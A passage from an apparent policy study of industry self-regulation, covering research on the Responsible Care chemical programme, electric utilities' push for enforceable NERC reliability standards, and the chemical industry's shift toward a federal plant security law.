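The same two economists reached a much more favourable result when they studied accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent.

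Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, describe their instrument for membership as the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules already required firms to cut these pollutants, so a firm that emitted a lot of them could promise to reduce pollution under Responsible Care at little extra cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argued that the equipment for capturing the pollutants had little to do with preventing falls or explosions.

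The favourable result depends heavily on this instrument. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used propensity score matching, which compares members with non-members that have similar measured characteristics, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Adding this to the members' actual rate gives their estimated rate without membership, which implies a fall of a little under a third. Matching cannot correct for differences that the data do not record, so the smaller figure is not necessarily more accurate.

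The larger estimate also has problems. It rests on only 304 accidents and was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The model also implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year, but 6.70 in the narrower category of process accidents and breaches of safety rules related to the codes. The narrower category cannot exceed the total, so at least one of these figures must be badly off. The study gives some reason to think membership reduced accidents, but it does not establish by how much.

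Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attributed the difference between the accident and pollution results to costs and benefits. A company that has fewer accidents may pay less for insurance and liability, and managers can often prevent accidents by focusing more on safety. Workers have an obvious interest in cooperating. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and because some of the listed chemicals were unregulated, a company might gain nothing by emitting less of them. Because Responsible Care was a response to the Bhopal disaster, plant managers may also have prioritized its process safety codes.

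If this explanation is right, a voluntary code works best where members benefit privately from following it, and a mandate adds most where the benefit goes mainly to other people. Differences in reporting could also explain some of the contrast. If joining led a company to record its emissions more fully, its measured pollution would rise even if its actual pollution did not. A death or several hospital admissions would be harder to overlook, whether or not the company had joined.

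### Certification by outsiders

The association changed the programme soon after the period these studies cover. In 2002 it answered Lenox's criticism by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In 2005 independent certification became compulsory for every Responsible Care participant. According to a federal report that King cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

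The evidence on accidents does not show that certification made members safer, although it should have made it harder to join without performing. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' accident records after 2005 with the change at non-members' plants. This difference-in-differences method removes fixed differences between the two groups, but it assumes that their records would otherwise have moved in parallel. The average effect of certification was statistically insignificant. Because serious accidents are rare, a modest improvement could have gone undetected. If membership had already prevented many accidents, certification would also have had fewer left to prevent.

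In an appendix, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) also raised a doubt about the earlier accident study. In their data, firms whose emissions contained a larger share of hazardous air pollutants were less likely to belong to Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had found the opposite, and their explanation of why their instrument worked depended on that finding. The two studies cover different years and set up their tests differently, so the disagreement does not refute the earlier result, but it is a reason to trust its large estimate less.

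| Study | Data | Method for dealing with the choice to join | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Emissions from 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Controls for size, focus and fame; fixed effects | Members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Emissions from 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Instrumental variables | Membership raised pollution by 15.9 percent |
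| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Accidents at 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Instrumental variable; matching | Membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 0.66 with matching |
| Li and colleagues | Accidents at 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Difference-in-differences | Certification had no significant average effect |

### What applies to security

These studies measured pollution and accidents, so they do not show whether members guarded their plants better than non-members did. The data on the programme before certification also end in 2001, before ACC adopted its Security Code.

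The studies do show that companies can join a code without carrying it out. This weakens one argument for levelling costs, because membership alone does not prove that a company bears costs that non-members avoid. The Security Code was stricter than the codes King and Lenox studied because it required third parties to confirm that physical protections were in place, but a company could still do the minimum needed to pass.

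It is harder to say whether security resembles accident prevention or pollution control. An attack could destroy a company's plant and kill its workers, so the company has a private reason to guard it. But many of the victims of a toxic release could be neighbours, and a fence or a guard costs money whether or not anyone attacks. Accidents also happen often enough to show managers where their precautions are failing, while a plant that has never been attacked might be well guarded or just lucky.

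Firms outside Responsible Care may also matter more for security than they did for pollution. Lenox speculated that the public would not be very concerned about small firms' absence from the program. But a small firm that emits little may still store enough of a toxic chemical to attract an attacker and endanger others.

King and Lenox could test the industry's claims about pollution only because the government made companies publish their emissions. They concluded that effective self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", and pointed to the nuclear industry, whose safety institute had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it. The institute had twice shown the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Chemical companies could not publish their security weaknesses without helping attackers, but a federal inspector could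 examine those weaknesses in confidence. Companies with good security therefore had a reason to want an inspector, who could vouch for them and penalise members that had done no more than sign up.

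## Electric utilities seek enforceable rules, 1996 to 2005

Utilities had followed voluntary rules for about thirty years before NERC asked Congress for binding ones. NERC's general counsel, David N. Cook, explained the change in prepared testimony to a Senate committee in June 2001 (Cook, 2001). He thought the voluntary system had worked very well for most of that time and traced its decline to competition in the electricity business.

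### How competition weakened the voluntary rules

A traditional utility owned the power stations, high-voltage lines and local wires in its area and served the customers there. Its rates let it recover the cost of running the system reliably, so following NERC's rules cost its owners little. Neighbouring utilities were partners that could send power in an emergency.

In the 1990s this arrangement began to break down. Massey, Fleishman and Doyle recount in *Reliability-Based Competition in Wholesale Electricity* that Congress encouraged wholesale competition with a 1992 law, and that FERC followed in 1996 with rules that opened transmission lines to other sellers. Utilities that had cooperated now competed to sell power. Cook told the senators that the old ways of recovering reliability costs had either disappeared or become inadequate. A company that spent money on reliability might therefore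 be unable to charge customers for it, while a rival that spent less could offer a lower price.

The rules were costly partly because they restricted sales. Operators generally limited the power on each line so that the grid could lose its largest line or generator at any moment without further failures. In early 2001, California's grid operator had to cut off customers in the north of the state, although power stations in the south could have supplied them, because the main link between the two regions was already carrying as much as it safely could. In the summer of 2000, coordinators on the eastern grid often cut sales from the cool north to the hot south. The sellers lost business, and the buyers had to pay for more expensive power or disconnect customers on interruptible service.

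A company that ignored the limits could keep selling. Cook said that operators had several times that summer left equipment loaded above its known limits for long periods, and that some companies had decided that breaking the rules was cheaper than following them. NERC could respond only with peer pressure. Cook had also begun to hear suggestions that NERC should relax the rules so that more power could flow.

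Cook gave no count of the violations, and as NERC's lawyer he was arguing its case. *Testimony of Kevin A. Kelly* (Kelly, 2001) supports him on this point. Kelly, a FERC staff official who took no position on NERC's bill, told the same hearing that changes in the industry had made violations more tempting and more frequent.

Competition does not explain every failure. Massey and colleagues note that many American blackouts happened before wholesale competition began, and Kelly blamed the northeastern blackout of 1965 on poor and uncoordinated operating practices. Utilities could be careless without having any rivals, but competition gave them a reason to break the rules deliberately.

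### Leaning on the grid

Cook's clearest example of a profitable violation was "leaning on" the grid, which means taking power without arranging for anyone to supply it. A company can do this because all the generators on each of North America's three large grids turn in step, and electricity flows over every available line. With very few exceptions, nobody can steer it down a particular one. Cook compared the generators to riders on a tandem bicycle. If one stops pedalling, the other must work harder to keep up the speed.

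Suppose utilities A, B and C share a grid whose largest power station produces 300 megawatts (MW). They keep 300 MW of spare generation ready in case that station fails. On a hot afternoon, A's customers use 100 MW more than A has arranged to supply. At $1,000 per megawatt-hour, buying enough power for one hour would cost A $100,000. A buys nothing, but its customers' lights stay on because B's and C's generators automatically produce more.

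Suppose also that A returns the same amount of energy overnight, when it costs only $5,000. A has saved $95,000, but for an hour the grid had only 200 MW to spare, and losing its largest station would have caused a blackout. If the chance of losing the station in that hour was 1 in 1,000, and a blackout would have cost each utility and its customers $50 million, A exposed each of the three to an expected loss of $50,000. On average, A still comes out $45,000 ahead, while B and C lose $50,000 each.

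B and C have no good way to protect themselves. They could buy another 100 MW of spare generation, but then they would be paying for A's precautions. A fine of more than $45,000 would remove A's profit if A were certain to pay it, but it would have to be larger if A might not be caught.

In this example, B and C have two separate reasons to want a rule. They are at a competitive disadvantage, since a utility that buys its power honestly pays $100,000 for what A gets for $5,000. They also face the danger of a blackout, which would remain even if A sold electricity in a different market. Levelling costs with competitors could therefore have been part of the utilities' motive, but they would have wanted enforcement even without that motive.

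In the Senate debate of June 2000, Frank Murkowski, chairman of the energy committee, said that a Midwestern utility had taken power it was not entitled to during a heatwave the previous summer (Congressional Record, 2000). He said the utility, which he did not name, had not told the other utilities on the grid and had paid no penalty, and that its actions had come close to endangering the power supply in several states.

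Leaning also differs from staying outside a chemical industry code, which a company might do for years. Any utility could be short of power one week and have plenty the next, so it might gain from breaking the rules in July and suffer from another utility's breach in August. If most utilities saw themselves as possible victims, most of the industry would probably support a law, and no fixed group of outsiders would oppose it.

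### The 1996 outages and the coalition

Two large outages hit the western United States in July and August 1996. In one, a tree touched a power line in Idaho, and the disturbance spread, shutting down the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant and cutting off customers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and the desert Southwest. The Secretary of Energy set up a task force under Phil Sharp, a former congressman. NERC convened its own panel of outside experts in August 1997.

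Both groups recommended making the voluntary rules mandatory. They proposed a self-regulatory organization under FERC's oversight, modelled on the securities industry, in which stock exchanges write and enforce rules for their members and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises them.

Before any law required it, western utilities signed contracts that obliged them to follow reliability standards. They filed the contracts with FERC, which could then enforce them against privately owned utilities. Kelly told the Senate that this scheme depended on companies volunteering, and that if a city-owned utility, a cooperative or a federal power agency broke its contract, the other parties might have to sue in a state court. Still, western utilities chose to accept enforceable obligations, which suggests that at least some of the industry's interest in enforcement was sincere.

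NERC and a group of industry associations drafted the bill that became S. 2071. During the debate, Murkowski listed its supporters, including the associations of investor-owned utilities, city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives. He also named the Electric Power Supply Association, which represented independent power producers, and the Electricity Consumers Resource Council, which represented large customers. A year later, Cook also listed state regulators, state consumer advocates and equipment manufacturers.

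The support of the city-owned utilities and cooperatives is significant because FERC had no general authority over them. Together with federal power agencies, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the utilities on the Texas grid, they owned about a third of the country's transmission facilities. S. 2071 would have made all of them follow the rules. If investor-owned utilities had wanted the law mainly to raise rivals' costs, the city-owned utilities and cooperatives would probably have opposed it. An association's endorsement does not show that every member agreed, but it is hard to find a group in the industry that the bill was meant to hurt.

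The position of independent producers and large customers is less certain. Their associations appear on Murkowski's list but not on Cook's. Their members had a particular interest in long-distance trade, which strict limits on transmission could restrict, so opposition from them would have been a warning that incumbent utilities might use the rules against competitors. But Cook said only that the coalition "includes" the groups he named and gave no reason for leaving anyone out, so the two lists do not show that either association had changed its mind.

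The Senate passed S. 2071 by unanimous consent on 30 June 2000, according to the Congressional Record. Slade Gorton, its sponsor, said that some companies could "game" the transmission system without consequences. Murkowski preferred a broader bill that would also encourage new power stations and lines, but he could not reach agreement with the committee's Democrats. The House had similar difficulty with a wider bill on retail competition, which Bliley and Barton were negotiating, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Electricity legislation goes to US House*. S. 2071 died in the House.

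S. 2071 would have done little to change the rates Cook complained about. It would have spread the new organisation's own costs across all electricity consumers, but each company would have paid for its own compliance. The bill was therefore a poor way for utilities to raise their income, if that was their main reason for wanting a law.

### The 2003 blackout

A blackout on 14 August 2003 affected more than fifty million people in eight states and two Canadian provinces. NERC's investigators found that several companies had violated its standards and that these violations contributed directly to the start of the blackout. Michehl Gent, NERC's president, reported these findings at a hearing in February 2004 and said that the blackout would not have happened if Congress had passed the reliability law two years earlier (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Blackout in the Northeast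 and Midwest*, 2004).

That claim goes further than his evidence. The joint US and Canadian task force on the blackout had found that FirstEnergy, the utility at the centre of the failure, did not understand the condition of its own system and had not controlled the trees near its lines. It also found that the organisations overseeing the wider grid had failed to provide effective diagnostic support. The prospect of a fine might well have persuaded FirstEnergy to cut the trees, but it is less clear that it would have corrected the other two problems. None of the three closely resembles the deliberate, profitable violations that Cook had described.

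The blackout provided better evidence that voluntary rules were not enough to prevent careless operation. NERC's investigators found the same weaknesses in tree-cutting, training and monitoring that studies of earlier blackouts had identified. In October 2003, while its investigation continued, NERC asked all 168 organisations that controlled parts of the grid to check their own practices. Of the 166 that replied, almost all considered themselves compliant. Most of them may have been right, but NERC did not rely on their answers and announced that it would audit every one of them over three years, beginning with the largest.

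Gent also wanted a law to hold companies to the promises they had made while the blackout was fresh in their minds. Chief executives across the industry supported NERC's reforms in February 2004, but he worried that with time "priorities will shift, people will move on".

By February 2004 the Senate had passed the reliability provisions three times, once alone and twice within larger energy bills, so opposition to them was not the main reason that Congress took so long. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted to pass them separately again because she and others objected to unrelated parts of the larger bill. Pete Domenici, who now chaired the energy committee, wanted to keep them in the larger bill.

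Domenici's approach eventually succeeded. The House passed the Energy Policy Act 275 to 156 on 28 July 2005, the Senate passed it 74 to 26 the next day, and President Bush signed it on 8 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Utility Provisions in House-Passed H.R. 6, 109th Congress*. The votes were on a whole energy bill, so they are a poor measure of support for Section 215.

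### Who would write the rules

Throughout this campaign, NERC asked for government enforcement of rules that the industry would write. Cook told the Senate that industry self-regulation was "superior to a government system" and gave three reasons not to hand the whole job to FERC.

His first reason was that FERC lacked jurisdiction over a third of the transmission system and had no clear authority over reliability. This explains why Congress needed to pass a law but not why the industry should write the standards. S. 2071 gave FERC jurisdiction over all users of the high-voltage grid so that it could approve and enforce standards. Congress could have let FERC write them in the same provision.

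Cook's second reason is more convincing. The United States and Canada share a grid, which needs a common set of rules, and the Canadians would not have accepted rules from an American agency. A private international body could write one set of standards, with FERC supervising it in the United States and Canadian regulators in Canada.

The third reason was expertise. Hundreds of industry volunteers worked on NERC's standards, and FERC had neither the engineers nor the money to replace them. Cook proposed that the industry supply the technical knowledge while FERC made sure the process was fair. FERC could hire engineers, and Moot later told the Senate that it had set up its own reliability division in October 2004, but Cook argued that matching the industry's knowledge would not be cost-effective.

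These reasons could be sincere and still suit companies that wanted to control the rules, and the industry's earlier history suggests that it valued control. After the 1965 blackout, the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, reported to President Johnson that no single state could effectively regulate an interstate grid, and members of Congress introduced legislation to give the commission a central role in reliability. According to Cook, the industry formed NERC in response, and Congress did not pass the legislation. Massey and colleagues record that in 1969 the commission's chairman, Lee White, complained that he could do nothing about reliability "except plead or advise or counsel". A House proposal of the late 1970s to let FERC set reliability standards did not become law.

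By 2001, the industry was asking for the federal involvement that it had helped to avoid in the 1960s. Utilities now wanted the government to enforce the rules, but they still wanted to write the rules themselves. This position makes sense if they had come to doubt one another's compliance but still did not trust FERC's engineering.

Fear that FERC would impose its own rules probably doesn't explain why utilities began asking for a law. When FERC approved the western contracts in 1999, it said it did not intend to take over the industry's role in developing reliability criteria. The threat became more serious after the 2003 blackout. The task force urged FERC to make the standards enforceable under its existing powers if Congress failed to act, and Massey and colleagues thought the courts would probably allow it. Domenici said some people worried that FERC would try this and tie up the industry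 in litigation. By then, NERC had been seeking a law for more than six years.

Some changes to the bill between 2000 and 2005 reduced the industry's influence. The text of S. 2071 in the Congressional Record (2000) gave FERC 60 days after the comment period to rule on each proposed standard, which it could extend by 90 days. If FERC missed the deadline, the standard took effect anyway. The final version, in U.S. Congress' *Electricity Modernization Act of 2005* (2005), made a standard effective only when FERC approved it.

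| Subject | S. 2071, passed by the Senate in 2000 | Section 215, enacted in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| A standard on which FERC has not ruled | Takes effect after the deadline | Has no effect until FERC approves it |
| FERC's deference to the industry body | Due weight on technical content, no deference on competition | The same |
| State reliability rules | Valid unless inconsistent with a federal standard | The same, and New York may set stricter rules |
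| Cyberattacks | No mention | Included in the definition of reliable operation |

The last row shows that the campaign had little to do with attacks. S. 2071 did not mention cybersecurity, and neither did the definition of reliable operation in the House energy bill that Massey and colleagues quoted in 2004. The proposal that utilities originally supported lacked the phrase that later led to disputes about who should write cybersecurity rules.

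Both versions also limited how far any one part of the industry could control the standards. S. 2071 required a board of independent directors only. It also barred any two sectors from controlling the organisation and any single sector from vetoing its decisions. Section 215 requires the organisation to be independent of the grid's users, owners and operators. An industry that only wanted protection from competitors would have had little reason to accept these terms, or FERC's duty to judge for itself how each standard affected competition. The industry did, however, keep the power to draft the standards.

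People outside NERC had reservations about industry-written rules. Kelly preferred legislation to contracts, but he did not endorse NERC's version, and he wanted any law to let states and companies challenge rules they thought unfair. He also warned that mandatory rules alone would not make the grid reliable. The blackout task force told regulators to ensure that reliability requirements did not become "a smokescreen for noncompetitive practices". Domenici reported doubts that NERC and the industry would solve the problems efficiently.

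Some of these concerns turned out to be justified. FERC's staff found ambiguities and technical inadequacies in the standards that NERC submitted in 2006, although Moot noted that NERC itself had acknowledged many of the deficiencies. The findings suggest that rules written for cooperating engineers were not ready to support fines. They do not show that utilities had deliberately kept the rules weak, since many were written when nobody could enforce them.

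### State law and legal protection

There is little sign that utilities wanted the law in order to escape state regulation. Industries that seek federal law for this reason are usually responding to states that have passed different or stricter rules, but Cook did not complain of any. He complained that companies on the same grid were breaking common rules. He also pointed out that 80 percent of power outages began on local distribution systems, which would remain entirely under state control.

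NERC negotiated the clauses on state authority with representatives of the states, and the national association of state regulators joined its coalition. S. 2071 left the states in charge of the adequacy and safety of electric service. Companies could still challenge state measures, because FERC had 90 days to rule on an alleged conflict between a state's action and a federal standard and could suspend the action in the meantime. But the bill also let regional bodies propose variations from the national standards, which would be strange for an industry to accept if its main aim was uniformity. The enacted law moved further from uniformity by including a special permission for New York.

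S. 2071 offered narrow legal protection. It presumed that the new organisation's activities complied with antitrust law, as did those of members who pursued its objectives in good faith under its rules. Opponents could rebut the presumption in court. The protection made sense because competitors who meet to agree on operating rules and penalties can look like a cartel. Antitrust law had been one of the obstacles to stronger discipline under Responsible Care. S. 2098, a broader U.S. Senate bill that Murkowski introduced in February 2000, also contained a section on antitrust.

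The presumption would not have helped a utility whose customers sued it over a blackout. Neither S. 2071 nor Section 215 gave companies general immunity for following the standards. Cook did not mention antitrust or liability protection when he listed the goals of reliability legislation. Utilities might have welcomed both protections, but they supported a law that offered little of either.

The larger energy bill at one stage contained a liability shield for producers of MTBE, a petrol additive. Domenici worked to remove it from the slimmed-down version that followed. At the February 2004 hearing, Cantwell acknowledged this and called the shield one of the earlier bill's most outrageous provisions, which many senators could not accept. The reliability provisions were part of the same package, so a dispute over protection that utilities had not requested hindered their passage.

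## Chemical makers seek a federal security law, 2001 to 2006

The chemical makers took longer than the utilities to support a federal security law. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, ACC's president criticised the first chemical security bill before a Senate subcommittee. By 2005 ACC was telling senators that the country needed such a law, though its views on what the law should contain had hardly changed.

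### How ACC changed its position

Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey had introduced the 2001 bill. Webber, who was then ACC's president, offered to work with Corzine to improve it, but he spent most of his testimony defending the existing arrangements. He described ACC's newly published site security guidelines and went through about fifteen federal laws that he argued already promoted safety and security. Some were relevant, such as the Clean Air Act, which required plants to plan for accidental releases, but others, such as the laws on flammable fabrics and child-resistant packaging, were not. He named no law that required a chemical plant to assess its defences against terrorists.

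Webber also objected that the bill duplicated existing powers and that some of its clauses were broad enough to apply to anyone driving a car. He said it could make a plant's owner criminally responsible for a release caused by terrorists, which would "make it a crime to be a victim of a crime". He opposed the bill's rules on equipment and raw materials, and feared it would give terrorists access to information about plants' weaknesses. He wanted the new Office of Homeland Security to take charge of the subject, and asked Congress to fund a full Justice Department study of the industry's vulnerabilities.

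Corzine's bill did not become law. Sal DePasquale, a security specialist who had worked with ACC on its guidelines, told Congress at a June 2005 hearing that the industry had killed it (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Preventing Terrorist Attacks on America's Chemical Plants*, 2006).

The same record shows that ACC changed its mind after November 2001, when Webber was relying on voluntary guidelines and existing law, but before the hearing. Durbin and Markey each described the timing differently. When Markey asked whether ACC would support mandatory federal standards, Durbin said that it had been saying so all along. At the end of the hearing Markey called it "an historic day" on which the industry had changed its position. Yet Markey had produced an e-mail, sent earlier that year, in which Durbin wrote that ACC's members had told the Senate they supported federal legislation. Cilluffo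 cited an ACC statement of 26 April 2005 that also announced its support.

ACC's own later account suggests that it had accepted binding rules for some plants by 2002. Late that year, Congress passed the Maritime Transportation Security Act, which put the Coast Guard in charge of security at ports and many waterside plants. Speaking for ACC in July 2005, Durbin told the Senate that it had supported this law throughout its passage. He also said that ACC had agreed with federal auditors who, in 2003, recommended developing a law to make high-risk plants assess their weaknesses and correct them. ACC therefore seems to have moved towards a general law at some point between 2003 and April 2005.

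In the meantime, ACC's members had begun paying for the Security Code, which gave them a reason to want others to pay too. Regulation had also become more likely. Representative Loretta Sanchez said that Tom Ridge, President Bush's homeland security adviser, and Christine Whitman, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wrote to the Washington Post in October 2002 that voluntary efforts alone were not sufficient. A company that expected a law would want to help write it. The two pressures grew together, so their timing does not show which one led ACC to seek a law.

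Throughout this period, ACC wanted a security agency, not the EPA, to regulate plant security. Congress had deliberately given DHS no direct power to regulate private industry when it created the department, so only a new law could put DHS in charge. The EPA already had authority over accidental releases, and people had proposed that it use this authority to regulate security. An EPA official testified in June 2005 that this would expose the agency to long litigation. A law that named DHS would therefore have protected chemical makers from a regulator they did not want, as well as from careless competitors.

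### What members had spent, and the credit they wanted

ACC's figure of more than $2 billion since September 2001 comes to a little under $1 million for each of its members' 2,040 sites. Over the nearly four years to July 2005, it averages about $520 million a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of the $460 billion in annual sales that ACC claimed for the whole American industry. Members' own sales were lower, so their true share was somewhat higher. A cost of this size would rarely have decided which company won a customer, though it might have mattered at a site with a thin profit or an expensive security problem. The number of such sites is not clear from the average.

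Sanchez gave better evidence that some companies wanted to equalize costs. At the June hearing she said many people in the industry had told her that financial incentives would not lead any of them to act without regulation. They wanted rules that would force everyone "to play at the same level". Her account is second-hand, but she said she was no great supporter of regulation, and she was reporting conversations rather than a trade association's prepared statement.

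ACC was also shrinking. Webber put its membership at 180 companies in November 2001, and Durbin put it at 132 in June 2005 and 128 a month later. Neither man gave a reason for the decline. If companies left to avoid the Security Code, free riding was getting worse just as ACC began to ask for a law, but mergers and the cost of membership could also explain the decline.

In his Senate testimony, Durbin attributed the phrase "a level playing field" to Richard Falkenrath, a former deputy homeland security adviser, who had told the committee in April that ACC's members deserved "a common set of expectations" for all chemical plants. Used this way, the phrase need not refer to price competition. A company could want common expectations because it feared that an attack on another company's plant would lead Congress to punish the whole industry.

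ACC's request for credit is easier to connect with costs. Cilluffo warned of a "double sunken cost", in which a company pays for security voluntarily and then pays again because new regulations supersede its work. Suppose securing a site costs $1 million, which an ACC member pays in 2003 and a law makes an outsider pay in 2007. If DHS accepts the member's work, both have paid the same. If DHS makes the member repeat its assessment by a different method for $200,000, the member has paid $1.2 million, and the law has put the more careful company at a disadvantage. If DHS instead excused members from inspection, they could let their protections lapse while outsiders could not.

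Durbin had denied wanting an exemption. Turner, speaking for DuPont, made the same request for credit on grounds of "efficiency and fairness". Both pointed to the Coast Guard, which had accepted the Security Code as an alternative way to meet its requirements under the 2002 port law. It regulated roughly 240 chemical plants, including most of the largest. These plants still had to assess their vulnerabilities, carry out security plans and admit inspectors. ACC could therefore cite an agency that recognised the Code without giving up its oversight.

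Turner recommended the Coast Guard's rules as the model for the highest-priority chemical plants. One DuPont plant kept following those rules voluntarily after it stopped receiving the cargo that made them mandatory. This suggests that the rules were useful, or at least that they cost DuPont little once it had paid to comply. It also suggests that a law on this model would have required little more of DuPont than it was already doing.

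Carol Andress of Environmental Defense, a campaign group, was more suspicious. She told the Senate that the industry supported federal standards "so long as their companies get special exemptions" (Andress, 2005). But she also thought companies should get credit for earlier work, and wanted DHS to check that work plant by plant against each requirement of the law. This was compatible with what Durbin had asked for. The disagreement was mostly about how closely officials would check the work.

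That question mattered because the Code's outside check was not demanding. DePasquale said that, as he understood it, the outsiders confirmed only that a company had installed the protections it had chosen, not whether they were adequate. He compared this to a patient who diagnoses his own serious illness, decides he needs an aspirin, and has someone confirm that he took it. He acknowledged that the process might have changed since he worked on it.

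Journalists had found weaknesses at plants that followed the Code. Andress reported that the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review and CBS had made more than 100 visits to facilities in several cities. At one Baltimore plant that had passed ACC's outside check, a reporter walked through an unguarded gate, reached two full railcars of chlorine and left without anyone stopping him. These visits do not show how common such lapses were, because the reporters chose where to go and Andress chose which cases to describe. Evidence that the Code was working was also thin. Federal auditors had visited ten plants that followed it, and all ten said they had made significant progress.

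The reporter got into the Baltimore plant even though it was subject to binding Coast Guard rules and a city security ordinance as well as the Code. The case weakens ACC's claim that its members had already done their part, but it also shows that a mandate would achieve little unless inspectors tested whether a plant's protections worked. At the June hearing, Markey asked Durbin whether ACC would support mock attacks for this purpose. Durbin said that ACC's members had not discussed the idea.

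### Trade groups with other priorities

The refiners and petrochemical makers said they opposed a new law because it could disrupt their exchange of information with agencies. According to Bandy's written statement on their behalf, the Coast Guard already regulated most of the country's 150 or so refineries and 200 petrochemical plants. This may better explain why they disagreed with ACC. A refiner that spent money on security could expect most of its competitors to face the same federal rules. ACC's members could not, because the Coast Guard's rules covered at most about 12 percent of their sites, even if every regulated chemical plant belonged to a member. A new law would therefore have done more to level costs for ACC's members than for the refiners.

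The fertilizer trade took a position between the two. Summers did not oppose all regulation, but he asked Congress to give small rural dealers credit for what they had done and to treat them as low-risk. More than 2,500 of about 6,500 dealers had completed a voluntary security assessment. He also mentioned a bill by Representative Ron Lewis that would have given the trade a tax credit for some of its security costs.

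ACC's requests posed little threat to such dealers. Durbin wanted rules in proportion to risk, whereas a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have preferred requirements that cost every firm the same regardless of size or risk. A dealer with eight employees would have struggled under a uniform rule but might have had to do very little under ACC's terms.

Summers did favour regulating one product, ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer that terrorists had used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. When Markey pressed him, Summers said that the industry already recognised the need to regulate sales and that a bill was coming. He personally thought the rules would probably have to cover every bag. A single dealer who sold to a bomber could discredit all the others, so this is a clearer case of a trade protecting its shared reputation than his comments on fences and assessments.

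### State and city rules

Durbin had warned that a patchwork of state rules might conflict, but most of the state and local measures he described to the Senate in July 2005 suited ACC's members well:

- Maryland had passed a law that, by his account, mirrored the Security Code.
- Baltimore's ordinance accepted the Code as an alternative means of compliance.
- New Jersey recognised the Code as a "best practice" for chemical plants.
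- New York had passed a law that ACC supported, although he did not say how closely it followed the Code.

A company that followed the Code would have had little extra to do in Maryland, Baltimore or New Jersey, while competitors that did not follow it would have had more to do wherever the rules were compulsory. This explains how ACC could support state laws and still ask for a federal one. A state law based on the Code levelled costs within that state, and a federal law could do so across the country. If ACC had mainly wanted to escape state regulation, it would have been more likely to fight the Maryland and New York bills.

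Turner's position was closer to defensive preemption. She said that chemical security should follow "a clear federal program rather than a patchwork of state and local programs", which left less room for state rules than Durbin's wording did. But neither she nor Durbin explicitly asked Congress to bar states from going further. DuPont and ACC may have wanted such a bar, but they did not publicly make it a condition of their support that summer.

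New Jersey gave chemical makers the best reason to want a federal law. According to Andress, the state's Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act required companies with large quantities of an especially dangerous substance to submit a risk plan for approval and assess ways to prevent accidents. They also paid a fee based on the type and amount of the chemical, so keeping less of it saved money. Andress credited the programme with getting 290 wastewater plants to stop using chlorine gas.

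In November 2005 New Jersey went further, making security practices compulsory for chemical plants and requiring those already covered by the accident law to review whether they could use inherently safer technology. A federal law that barred stricter state rules would now have protected ACC's members from a requirement they strongly disliked. But ACC had declared its support for a federal law at least seven months earlier, so New Jersey's new rules could have made it care more about the terms but cannot explain its original request.

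### The dispute over inherently safer technology

The Security Code required companies to consider inherently safer technology, and ACC's members were proud of their record on it. Durbin noted that nine experts, all then working for ACC member companies, had written the leading reference book on the subject. Turner said DuPont had cut one site's stock of propylene, a flammable gas, to a fifth of its former size. It had also redesigned a process to replace sulfur dioxide, which is dangerous to inhale, with a chemical of very low toxicity.

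ACC objected to officials having the final say. At the June hearing, Markey asked Durbin whether ACC would support enforceable federal standards that went beyond its members' voluntary measures, and Durbin said yes. Durbin also had no objection to protecting whistleblowers. But he said no when Markey asked about a duty to replace toxic chemicals or processes with safer ones when this was technically and economically feasible.

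Durbin gave the Senate several reasons. A change that reduces one danger may increase another. For example, a plant that stores less of a chemical may need more deliveries, bringing more trucks through the neighbourhood. Engineers had once considered chlorofluorocarbons and PCBs inherently safer because they reduced the risk of fire or explosion, and only later understood the harm these chemicals did to the ozone layer and to health. There was also no agreed way to measure how inherently safe a plant was, so an inspector would have had no clear standard to apply.

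He added that chemical plants have no standard processes, and that no small group of officials could understand them all. The EPA had considered a similar requirement when it wrote its accident rules in 1996, but concluded that making plants submit several process options for review would not lead to greater advances in safety. Turner said a proper evaluation took months or years, while security problems needed faster action. She also argued that a risk-based law would encourage safer technology without requiring it, because a plant that reduced its hazards could move into a lower tier with lighter obligations. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, had made the same point.

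Andress's proposal answered some of these objections. She wanted a company to evaluate safer chemicals, smaller quantities and smaller stocks, and to adopt them where practical. A company could decline if no safer process was feasible, if every safer process was far too expensive compared with the damage an accident could do, or if the alternative would be at least as dangerous. The last exception could have covered ACC's example of the extra trucks. The chief executive would have to certify the company's reasons, and DHS could intervene only if the company acted in bad faith.

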